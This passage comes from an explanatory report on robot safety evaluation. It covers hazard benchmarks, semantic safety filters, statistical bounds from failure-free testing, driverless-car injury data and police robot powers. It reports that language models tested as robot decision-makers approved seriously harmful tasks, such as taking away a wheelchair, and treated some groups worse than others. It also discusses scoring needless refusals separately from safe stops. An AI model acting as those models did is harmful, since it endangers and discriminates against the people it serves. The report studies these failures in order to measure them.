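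To test for such failures, they propose pairs of trials that differ in one relevant fact. In the lamp test, the request and the positions of the lamp and jug stay fixed, and only the route of the cord changes. A robot that moves the lamp both times has missed the hazard, and one that refuses both times keeps the jug safe but gives no evidence that it recognised anything. The result is convincing if the robot moves the lamp when the cord is free and first unhooks the cord, or asks for help, when it isn't. A robot that moved or refused at random would produce the right pattern in one pair out of four, so testers need many pairs. In the cloth test, they would vary whether the robot had verified the cleaning, been interrupted or merely recorded it as done, and measure how much paint ends up on white fabric.

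The Berkeley paper reports no experiments, so these tests are proposals. It also assumes that a faulty part of the robot can't bypass the safety mechanism. But the paired design fixes a weakness in ordinary safety tests, which a robot can pass by doing very little.

### The ASIMOV benchmarks

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks mainly test whether an AI model can recognise a danger described or shown to it. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the first one from real scenes and hospital injury reports. They used text- and image-generating software to turn this material into 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. They also generated "constitutions", written rules that steer a model's decisions, and reported a best alignment rate of 84.3%. If that means agreement with the benchmark's judgements, the model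 was wrong in about one case in six. The cases concentrate on danger, so a family would see a different error rate on an ordinary day.

The second version, described by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, adds questions about the limits of the robot's body. A model has to recognise that a box may be too heavy for the robot to lift, as well as that a child shouldn't be handed hot coffee.

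*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July. It is for models that plan a task and call other software to move the robot. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. The test is closer to a robot's real work because the model has to choose an action instead of labelling a scene.

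Google launched its latest planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on the same day. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model beats its predecessor and other leading models on one benchmark for following safety instructions and another for detecting people nearby. They also say it halted a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Google tested its own model, and a robot maker can't learn from a top ranking how often the model misses a person.

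Two of Google's other results relate to safety less directly. The model placed a video frame in the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time. Guessing would achieve 20%, but 57.4% is still far too low for a robot to rely on the model alone when deciding whether to lift the ban on the painty cloth. When the model had to find the moment something happened, such as a cup becoming full, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.5 m in that time.

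### When the instruction is the danger

A request can be dangerous even when the scene is harmless. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) tested large language models, programs that answer in text, as decision-makers for robots. The models included GPT-3.5, and the tests used no physical robot. In some tests, they described people by traits such as nationality, religion or disability and asked the models for decisions, including whom to trust. The models treated some groups worse than others, which would matter even more in a robot that judges suspects.

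In other tests, the researchers asked the models whether harmful tasks were acceptable and feasible for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm. One such task was taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, which leaves the person stranded even if the robot does it gently.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so these results don't show how a robot with a current model would answer. Newer models may refuse more of the tasks, but a maker can claim this only if it has tested the model it ships on the same questions and repeated the test after each update.

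As an alternative or addition to a better model, Tsai and colleagues propose giving the robot's software its task and its protective rules as separate inputs, with an outside check on who may change the rules. A rule against taking mobility aids from their users would then hold no matter who asked, and a guest could not cancel a restriction set by the homeowner. They leave open whether a learned policy would keep the two inputs separate after further training.

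### Turning common sense into limits on an arm

A robot also has to act on the dangers its model identifies. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, connected a language model to a safety filter on a robot arm. The system first maps the objects in the scene from 50 to 200 images. For each object, it prompts GPT-4o to judge whether the robot may move what it is holding above, under or around that object, whether it should take extra care nearby, and whether it may tilt what it is holding. If the robot is holding a cup of water and there is a laptop on the table, the system marks the space above the laptop as forbidden, and a barrier function keeps the robot's hand out of it.

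A person steered the arm five times in each of eight combinations of scene and held object. The researchers measured the share of time the arm broke any limit. The table shows the five combinations in which a filter for collisions alone left some violations.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books; cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books; cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
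| Laptop and books; lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel; lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel; knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped a robot arm controlled by learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

The zeros are good evidence that the filter enforces its rules, but not that the rules are right, because the system generated the rules it was scored against. Brunke and colleagues checked the rules separately against a list of more than 50 correct ones. When they asked the model about one object and relation at a time, it found 99% of the rules on the list, but only 60% of the rules it produced were correct. When they asked about everything at once, it found 78% of the list, and 29% of its rules were correct. The false rules make the robot avoid harmless places, which is a tolerable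 fault. The 99% is probably too high, since the researchers adjusted their questions until they were satisfied with the accuracy on a validation set.

The zero violation counts also exclude tilting, which the filter discourages but doesn't forbid, so a cup could still spill without counting as a violation. The scenes were static apart from what the robot moved. If someone put down a laptop after the mapping, there would be no forbidden region above it. The filter can close a region to the hand, but the lamp and jug would be harder still because the dangerous region depends on how much slack the cord has.

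### A four-legged robot that writes its own rules

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system that does not need a map of the place beforehand. A vision-language model takes images from the robot's camera and names, in text, places to use or avoid, such as "on the floor" or "around the wet-floor sign". A second network finds those objects in the image, and the system uses a depth camera to mark safe and unsafe squares on a floor map. A barrier function then keeps the robot out of the unsafe squares.

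Half of the test tasks told the robot to go somewhere it shouldn't, such as behind a line of traffic cones, and it passed if it stayed out. The other half were harmless, and it passed if it finished them. The simulated tests were set in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential street. The physical tests used Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory and repeated each of six tasks five times.

| Method | Simulation: harmless tasks finished | Simulation: unsafe tasks prevented | Real robot: harmless tasks finished | Real robot: unsafe tasks prevented |
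|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | – | – |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Rules written before seeing the place | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 | – | – |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The comparison in simulation is strong evidence that a robot needs to observe its surroundings before deciding on its rules. General rules written in advance prevented only five of the 30 unsafe tasks.

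In one of CORE's four failures on the real robot, the model blocked a harmless route. In the other three, the system misidentified something or put the boundary in the wrong place, and in two of these the robot entered an area it should have avoided. The barrier function enforced every boundary it was given, so better control would not have prevented any of these failures.

Two failures in simulation involved both validity and viability. The model missed the danger at a crucial moment and recognised it in a later image, when it was too late to keep the robot out. The model takes 4.1 seconds on average to produce its rules, and a walking person covers more than 6 m in that time. A model that reasoned for longer took 26.6 seconds and was less accurate.

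The floor map can also go out of date. CORE counts how often it has judged each square safe or unsafe, and treats the square as safe if at least half of those judgements were "safe". Suppose every look adds one judgement. If the robot has judged a square safe ten times and someone then spills oil there, it needs 11 unsafe judgements before it treats the square as unsafe. At one look every 4.1 seconds, that takes about 45 seconds. A maker could shorten this delay by giving recent observations more weight.

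Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that the robot will complete at least 90% of its journeys safely, provided they have estimated the model's detection errors correctly. They based that estimate on 100 images from their own test settings, so it could be wrong in other settings. The calculation also assumes 4 m of safe space around the robot, which is more than most kitchens have. Even if the 90% figure held in a home, a robot that made 20 journeys a day could enter an unsafe area twice a day.

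### Refusing and stopping halfway

CORE passes an unsafe task by stopping at the boundary, which is reasonable for a robot with nothing in its hands. But a home robot that refuses partway through a task, unlike a chatbot refusing a request, has already changed its surroundings, and stopping can leave someone in danger. If it stops because it detects a child while carrying a pan of boiling water, it is still holding the pan above the child. If it has helped an old man halfway out of his chair, stopping leaves him without support. If it drops a cooking task after lighting the hob, the hob stays lit.

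How a robot stops also matters. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. A person walking towards the arm covers an extra 22 cm in the additional 0.14 seconds, so the robot has to begin stopping sooner. If it begins at the distance it learned with an empty cup, it will either hit the person or splash them. The figures come from one trajectory of a fixed arm, and a walking robot would also have to keep its balance.

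Tsai and colleagues propose a paired test for this too. The robot makes the same delivery with an empty container and with a full one while a padded obstacle moves into its path. The testers measure how much distance the robot keeps from the obstacle, how much it spills and whether it needs help.

No single fallback is safe in every case. The San Francisco robotaxi that Yang and colleagues describe did harm because it moved when it should have stayed still, but the robot with the pan may need to move to put it down. A maker therefore has to plan a fallback for each stage of a task. For example, before the robot lifts the pan, it should check that there is a clear surface within its reach and out of the child's reach. If it gets a new request while holding the pan, it should still put the pan down.

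Test scores should distinguish between safe and unsafe ways of leaving a task unfinished. Tsai and colleagues would count "safe non-completion", where the robot doesn't finish the task but leaves everything in a stable state, separately from harmful failures and needless refusals. A benchmark that scores every refusal as safe would reward a robot even for stopping in an unsafe state, such as while holding a pan.

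### From a high score to safe behaviour

A written scenario usually includes the fact that matters. A model asked "Should the robot put the metal cup in the microwave?" doesn't have to work out that the cup is metal, but a robot in a kitchen does. Recognising a hazard in a picture is harder, but someone has still chosen the moment and pointed the camera at it. Some dangers don't show in a picture. A hot glass can look the same as a cold one, and Tsai and colleagues note that robots in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a household competition in simulation, get colour images, depth and the positions of their own joints, but no temperature reading.

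After recognising the danger, the robot has to locate it, choose a suitable limit and change its movement in time. Suppose it succeeds at recognition in 95% of cases, at location in 90% and at movement in 99%. If the errors are independent, it behaves safely in about 85% of cases, but a written test would measure only the 95% success rate at recognition. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, argues that making one layer of a robot safer does not guarantee that the whole robot is safe. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* likewise presents understanding of danger as one layer of protection, alongside physical and operational safety.

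The CORE results show that a model's score on single images is not enough to predict how well the robot will perform, and can be too low or too high. The vision-language model gave the right rules about unsafe places for 85% of single images. In simulation, the robot did better and prevented 28 of 30 unsafe tasks, partly because it could look again as it approached. On the real robot, mistakes in placing the boundary became more common.

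To find out whether a benchmark predicts behaviour, researchers would have to test the same situations in words, in pictures and on the robot, with harmless substitutes such as cool water and a child-sized dummy. Suppose a model answers 190 of 200 written questions correctly, and the robot then behaves safely in 150 of those 190 situations. For that robot with those sensors, a correct answer would predict safe behaviour 79% of the time. If the robot nearly always failed in the ten situations that the model got wrong, a maker could use the written test to reject bad models without trying them on a robot, but not to approve good ones. As with the monitor for humanoid stops, the rate of injury would also depend on how often each situation occurs. Benchmarks built from injury reports can't show how often a situation occurs, because they leave out the days when nothing went wrong.

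## Testing the robot and calculating what the tests show

Makers can also run the robot many times and count what goes wrong. This suits a learned policy because testers don't need to understand how it reaches its decisions. But serious harm is rare, so a dangerous robot can pass a short series of tests. Testers can use a simple calculation to work out how dangerous the robot could still be.

### What a test without failures shows

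Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the bound for two common test sizes as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

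A robot that succeeds in 20 trials out of 20 scores 100%, but its true success rate could be much lower. Researchers often report a two-sided 95% confidence interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. The lower end of that interval is 0.025^(1/20), or 83.2%, so the robot might fail about one time in six.

Corsi and colleagues ran a wheeled robot with a shield for 18 episodes without a collision. By the same formula, its true collision rate with the shield could be as high as 15% per episode. The experiment is better evidence that the shield helps than that the robot is safe. If the shield made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that all five collisions in the experiment fell in the episodes without it.

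Many robot experiments are even smaller. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for a real robot arm with five familiar test scenes for each of ten tasks. Each policy attempts each scene once, so a policy that opened a toy oven all five times could still fail up to 45% of the time. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, runs each policy ten times per task and warns that a success rate near 50% is then uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task. According to Gao and colleagues, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each policy.

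Success rates also leave out much of what a safety assessor needs. Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HAF-VLA*, tested humanoids on chores such as loading laundry and watering plants, with ten runs per task and partial credit for unfinished work. When a version of the software made a robot move dangerously, they stopped evaluating that version and reported "Unsafe" instead of a score. Stopping was sensible, but a safety claim would also need the number of runs before the dangerous movement and a description of what the robot did. Even ten safe runs out of ten would be consistent with a dangerous movement in up to 26% of runs.

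### From trials to hours and fleets

Injuries are easier to count per hour than per trial. If a robot causes serious injuries at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that it causes none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is 3.0. The earlier discussion of acceptable risk used an illustrative limit of one serious injury per million hours with people nearby. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets that limit therefore takes 3.0 million injury-free hours.

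If one injury occurs, the tester needs the probability of at most one injury to be 5%:

e^(−λT) × (1 + λT) = 0.05

The solution is λT = 4.74, so T is 4.74 million hours. The table converts these hours into calendar time, assuming that people are nearby whenever the robots work.

| Serious injuries during the test | Hours needed | 10,000 home robots, 3 hours a day | 15 traffic robots, 11 hours a day |
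|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 100 days | 50 years |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 158 days | 79 years |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 210 days | 105 years |

The tester has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose a maker plans for 3.0 million hours, has one injury and then extends the test to 4.74 million. The extension gives a robot exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The simple bounds don't allow for repeated looks at the results, but sequential tests do.

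A robot that only just meets the limit would pass the injury-free test 5% of the time. One with half the permitted injury rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it about 74% of the time. To be likely to pass, a maker therefore needs a robot much safer than the limit requires.

Completing the test in a hundred days would require putting 10,000 robots in homes, which is the release that the test was supposed to justify. The families would bear the risk during the test. If the true rate were five serious injuries per million hours, the robots would cause about 15 such injuries over the 3.0 million hours. The first would occur after about a week on average, so the maker could prevent most of the others if it learned of the injury and stopped the test immediately.

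Engineers knew about this problem long before robots used learned policies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing alone cannot establish the extreme reliability that some systems need. To show that it meets a limit of one failure per billion hours, which is common in aviation, a single machine would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3.0 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would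 take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The limit of one serious injury per million hours is a thousand times less demanding than the aviation figure, so testers can check it with a large fleet but not with a prototype or a small trial.

### What Hangzhou's robots could show

The 15 traffic robots in Hangzhou each work 11 hours a day, for a total of 165 hours a day, or 16,500 hours in 100 days. If they seriously injured nobody in that time, the 95% upper bound on their injury rate would be 3.0 / 16,500, or about 182 serious injuries per million hours. The illustrative limit is one per million hours. At the upper bound, the 15 robots would seriously injure someone about every 33 days.

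Even this weak claim requires an injury count, and neither SUPCON nor the Hangzhou police appears to have published one. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, a SUPCON manager said the company had tested the robots for thousands of hours in school zones, tourist areas, rush-hour traffic and bad weather. Testing in varied conditions is useful, but 5,000 hours without a serious injury would only lower the upper bound on the rate of serious injuries to about 600 per million hours.

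SUPCON's planned national fleet would provide evidence sooner. Two hundred robots working the same hours would reach 3.0 million hours in about 3.7 years, but those hours could be counted together only if all the cities recorded injuries in the same way and the robots did not change during that time.

### When the calculation misleads

The formulas assume that the trials are independent. Gao and colleagues point out that robot trials can be linked through a shared setup, operator or continuous run, and that an episode of 1,000 steps is still one trial. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information linked trials contain:

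n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each home and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same home. Suppose a maker runs 100 trials without a failure, 20 in each of five homes, and ρ is 0.5. The 100 trials provide about as much evidence as 9.5 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 3% to 27%. Large fleets have the same problem. If injuries depend mainly on something fixed about a home, such as a steep staircase, the three-hundredth hour in that home adds much less evidence than the first hour in a new one.

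The maker can't measure ρ, the correlation between test results, well when no test has failed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a model in which one failure can make the next more or less likely. The assessor has to state in advance how confident they are that the tests are correlated, whether positively or negatively. This makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to justify it.

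Unrepresentative test sites cause a different error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) formally states the usual assumption that test environments are independent random draws from the environments where the robot will be evaluated. Employees' homes are not a random draw from customers' homes. Suppose all serious injuries happen in homes with toddlers, and 3% of test homes have a toddler, compared with 15% of customers' homes. A rate of one serious injury per million hours in the test would then mean five per million among customers. A maker could choose test homes at random from its customer list, but families with toddlers might refuse more often than others.

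Unreported harm has a similar effect. If the maker hears of only one serious injury in five, it needs 15 million hours without a report to support a claim that would need only 3.0 million if every injury were reported. Owners may not report a scald if they blame themselves for it, so the robot should record falls, collisions and spills itself.

Those records also need to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use the example of a monitor that decides whether to stop a self-driving car's planned movement. In their invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervened needlessly twice and failed to intervene twice when it should have. The difference would be lost if the log recorded only "four failures". They show that an assessor who uses such coarse data can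 reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when trying to be cautious.

Software updates are another problem. Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that the simplest calculation assumes a finished machine in unchanging conditions. If a maker updates its 10,000 home robots every 30 days, each version accumulates only 900,000 hours, which gives an upper bound of 3.3 serious injuries per million hours at best. Combining the hours of several versions assumes that no update made the robot more dangerous.

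Zhao and colleagues suggest an argument for carrying some evidence over when the learned software changes. If a simple, unchanging safety system prevents most of the harm, the overall injury rate may stay roughly constant. The argument might apply to a wheeled robot with a separate scanner and brake. But it is only approximate, because new software can create dangers that the scanner was not designed to detect.

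### A test that moving the camera would have spoiled

Distribution shift can invalidate a result even if nobody changes the software. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with a real robot that put a battery in a box, closed a laptop and took headphones off a stand. They recorded the training demonstrations with three fixed cameras. During the tests, the robot used one camera at a time, in one of those three positions or one of three new ones.

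| Policy | Familiar camera positions | Unfamiliar camera positions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training on all three views | 80 of 90 | 48 of 90 |
| Improved training | 79 of 90 | 67 of 90 |

The robot succeeded in 80 of 90 runs with the cameras in familiar positions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 94%. With the cameras in unfamiliar positions, the success rate was 53%, far below that range. The interval was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the familiar positions. More runs with the cameras in those positions would have narrowed the interval without making it more relevant to unfamiliar ones.

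The improved method shows the policy two views of the same moment during training and penalises it for planning different movements. This helped most when the camera was in an unusual place. With the camera high above the table, the improved policy got the headphones off the stand in four of ten attempts, and the standard policy in none. But in simulation, the improved policy did worse than the standard one at a camera height left out of training, so a maker can't assume that a fix for one kind of shift works for another.

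The study measured whether the robot finished its task, not whether it endangered anyone. The researchers also turned off the robot's wrist camera, although that camera might have helped it cope. A knock to the head or a badly refitted camera could still shift a home robot's view, so its maker should test it with the camera displaced. Combined changes can be worse than single ones. In a benchmark that Gao and colleagues describe, changing one feature of the scene reduced the success of five models by 30 to 50%, and changing several at once reduced it by at least 75%.

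### Needing fewer hours

Simulation is the easiest way to run more trials, because nobody can be hurt in a simulated accident. But the results depend on how well the simulator reproduces contact, friction and people. Huang, Zhang and colleagues say that simulation benchmarks often overestimate real performance. Gao and colleagues describe a more encouraging comparison. Six versions of a robot's software had success rates in a carefully matched simulator that correlated strongly with their real ones (0.924, where 1 is perfect). That supports using the simulator to compare similar versions on similar tasks, but it doesn't show that the simulator accurately predicts the rate of rare injuries.

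To check the simulator, a maker can run the same situations in simulation and on the real robot. The zero-failure bound applies here too. If the simulator misses no real failures in 1,000 paired runs, it could still miss one in up to 0.3% of runs. A million more runs in simulation alone would not reduce that uncertainty.

Deliberate sampling of rare cases makes better use of each run. Suppose a toddler stands behind the robot in one out of 10,000 trips with a hot drink. A tester can put the toddler there in half of 2,000 simulated trips and then correct for having done so. In this method, called importance sampling, each result counts with a weight:

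weight = how often the situation occurs in use / how often it occurs in the test

The weight for trips with the toddler is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the robot scalds the toddler in ten of those trips and causes no harm in the others, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or one scald per million trips. Without this method, the tester would need about a million trips to expect a single scald.

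To make this estimate, the tester must know how often the situation occurs. If the toddler is behind the robot ten times as often as assumed, the true scald rate is ten times the estimate. Falsification, the search for failures, doesn't solve this, because a list of failures doesn't give a rate. Both the search and the estimate miss any hazard that nobody thought to simulate.

Staged scenarios replace the simulator with a real robot and the child with a dummy. Suppose that a child runs into the robot's path once every 500 hours, and that one collision in ten causes a serious injury. A tester pulls a child-sized dummy into the path 300 times, and the robot never hits it. The collision probability is then below about 1%, so the bound on serious injuries from this hazard is

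1/500 × 0.01 × 1/10 = 2 per million hours

Another 300 runs without a collision would halve this to one per million. Six hundred runs are far easier to arrange than three million hours and put no child at risk. But the limit covers injuries from every hazard, so this scenario alone would use up all of it. The other two numbers in the calculation are also guesses until someone measures them. A dummy on a rail moves more predictably than a child, and a learned policy might recognise the dummy by its shiny plastic face.

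Near misses provide more data than injuries because they happen more often. A maker could count every time the robot's hand passes within 10 cm of a person's head above a set speed. If there were 1,000 such events for each serious injury, one injury per million hours would correspond to one near miss per 1,000 hours, and 3,000 hours without a near miss would be enough evidence that the robot meets that injury rate. But measuring the ratio requires injury data, and the ratio can change. An update that teaches the robot to keep its hands away from heads might reduce near misses without making a fall any less likely.

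A similar measure for self-driving cars is the number of miles between disengagements, when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating the trend in disengagements is unsuitable for safety claims. It is also hard to tell whether an intervention prevented any harm. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, which depends on a model of how everyone would have moved.

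### Counting what engineers knew before the test

The calculations so far assume that nothing is known about the robot before the test. A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for each possible injury rate, based on earlier evidence, and updates these probabilities with the test results. In this calculation, unlike the earlier ones, 95% is the probability that the injury rate is below the limit, given the earlier evidence and the test results.

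When a test produces few or no injuries, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities. An engineer who picks a mathematically convenient curve for them may add assumptions that nobody can defend. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a partial statement, such as "we are 80% confident that the injury rate is below one per ten million hours". It then uses the starting probabilities that fit this statement but give the least favourable conclusion.

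The theorem by Zhao and colleagues shows that the worst case puts all the probability on two injury rates. For a test without injuries, one is the engineers' goal, ε, and the other is just above the limit, p. If θ is the prior confidence that the robot meets the goal, the confidence c after T injury-free hours is

c = θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

Suppose the limit p is one serious injury per million hours, the goal ε is a tenth of that, and θ is 80%. After 1.73 million injury-free hours, e^(−εT) is 0.841 and e^(−pT) is 0.177, so

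c = (0.8 × 0.841) / (0.8 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.177) = 0.95

The prior evidence has reduced the test from 3.0 to 1.73 million hours. The table shows how strongly the result depends on θ.

| Prior confidence that the robot meets the goal | Injury-free hours for 95% confidence | 10,000 robots, 3 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.27 million | 109 days |
| 80% | 1.73 million | 58 days |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 28 days |
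| 95% | none | none |

In the last row, the maker has assumed its conclusion and doesn't need a test, so the method is only as good as the evidence for θ. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that the method can make testing feasible if the assessor already has fairly high confidence in the machine. Zhao and colleagues would base that confidence on simulation, checks of the safety system, and how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be sound. An assessor can look at decades of industrial equipment for a wheeled robot with a scanner and brake, but hardly any such history exists for a humanoid that balances and cooks, so 80% would be hard to defend.

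One serious injury can also sharply lower the guaranteed confidence. If the engineers assume that no such robot could do better than one injury per 100 million hours, a single serious injury within the 1.73 million hours lowers the confidence from 95% to about 18%. In the worst case, which is now different, a robot that met the goal would be so safe that even one injury would be very surprising, so the injury makes it more likely that the robot misses the goal. A maker who uses this method has to report the drop as well as the earlier 95%.

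Salako and Muhammad also describe how to use these calculations to expand a fleet in steps. Each period of safe operation supports a claim about a limited period ahead, and the maker adds vehicles only as that claim becomes stronger. This doesn't reduce the total hours much, but it exposes fewer people while confidence is low.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless taxis are the nearest example of a learned machine that has operated among the public enough for its injury rate to be compared with that of people. *Certified Control* (2021) noted that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, claimed 20 million miles of driving, far short of the 275 million needed for a claim about deaths. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a claim about injuries needs fewer miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon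 and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. It reports that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

Waymo researchers led the study, and comparing the two sets of crash records requires adjustments, partly because people don't report every minor crash to the police. But the differences are large, and outsiders can check much of the crash data. The study is good evidence that the cars injured fewer people on the roads they used. It is much weaker evidence about deaths, because it covers only about a fifth of 275 million miles.

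The fact that home robots also use neural networks doesn't mean they will share this success. Waymo's cars do one task on mapped streets, and their crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. A home robot does dozens of tasks, and the human accident rates for them are hard to measure. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes of automated cars, but a family may never tell anyone about a bruise caused by a robot in the kitchen. A car can also usually stop without falling over, while some home robots may not be able to.

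Unlike Waymo's cars, traffic robots have no comparable human record to be measured against. Police forces count officers' injuries and complaints against them, but rarely the hours officers stand at junctions without colliding with anyone. There are also very few robots. Waymo's 56.7 million miles represent about 3.8 million hours of driving, at an assumed average of 15 miles an hour. Hangzhou's 15 robots would need about 63 years to work that many hours.

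## Deciding which police powers a robot may hold

Hazard analysis, safety filters and test hours all deal with unintended harm. Police officers also restrict and hurt people on purpose, using powers the law gives them. A robot that never collides with anyone could still stop an innocent person or, if armed, shoot one. Before giving a robot a power, a police force needs to know what a mistaken use would do to someone and whether anyone can show that such mistakes are rare enough.

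### Seven powers, from giving directions to killing

The table ranks seven powers roughly by the harm a mistake can do. The last column is a judgement about the testing and proof methods described so far.

| Power | Harm if the robot is wrong | What someone would have to show | Whether a known method can show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give information | A person misses a train or walks towards danger | Wrong answers are rare, especially in an emergency | Yes, by checking a sample of answers |
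| Observe and record | Police investigate an innocent person; bystanders lose privacy | Few recognition errors for any group; lawful use of the recordings | Partly: tests can measure errors, but only continuing audits can check the use |
| Warn | Embarrassment, and less trust in later warnings | A low share of wrongful warnings | Yes, by checking a sample of warnings against video |
| Block a path | A person cannot flee, reach a child or get to medicine | The robot gives way to anyone with an urgent reason to pass | No; tests can only limit injuries from contact |
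| Detain | An innocent person loses their liberty and may be hurt | Grounds for every stop, safe restraint and prompt release | No |
| Use less-lethal force | Serious injury, sometimes death | Force is lawful on each occasion | No; tests can only measure what the weapon does |
| Use lethal force | A wrongful death | A threat to life that nothing milder can stop | No |

Even letting a police robot give information is disputed. *Accountability*, part of a set of model rules from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, proposes that only human operators hold two-way conversations through a police robot, after giving their name and agency. General announcements would be exempt. The rule would stop a robot from answering a lost tourist's question by itself, which seems stricter than the likely harm requires.

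The case for letting robots observe is stronger. The legal paper *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari) describes the drones that police in Chula Vista, California, have sent to emergency calls since 2018. The department reports that a drone reaches a life-threatening call in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for a ground unit, and that operators close nearly a quarter of cases without sending anyone. In one case, the operator saw that a reported gun was a cigarette lighter and told the officers before they arrived. But a drone also films people who have nothing to do with the call, and testing the drone cannot show how police will later use the recordings. The Policing Project would require a warrant for robot surveillance wherever a human officer would need one.

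A robot that deliberately blocks a path may stop someone who is running from an attacker or needs an inhaler. It would have to recognise the emergency and move aside in time, but robots cannot yet reliably recognise such situations, even when nobody is in a hurry. Police can instead close a pavement with tape, which a person in an emergency can duck under. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) would ban robots from using any force against people, including nudging.

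Detaining someone requires legal grounds as well as physical strength. In the United States, police may stop a person only on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and only for a limited time. An officer has to explain the suspicion to a judge, but a neural network may output only a score. Physical restraint is a further problem. Engineers use the contact limits to reduce harm from unwanted contact, but a robot holding a struggling adult has to keep pressing. It would also need to notice if the person could no longer breathe.

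### Why most weapon alarms could be false

A robot that stops armed people would need a detector. Suppose a weapon detector raises the alarm for 95% of armed people, which is its sensitivity, and stays silent for 95% of unarmed people, which is its specificity. If 1 person in 10,000 is armed, a million passers-by produce these results on average:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed | 95 | 5 | 100 |
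| Unarmed | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

The detector raises about 526 false alarms for each true one. The share of alarms that are correct is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of people who are armed. Here it is 0.19%. A robot that detained everyone it flagged would hold about 50,000 innocent people to find 95 weapons, and would miss five.

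The detector is still 95% accurate, because it classifies 950,000 of the million people correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

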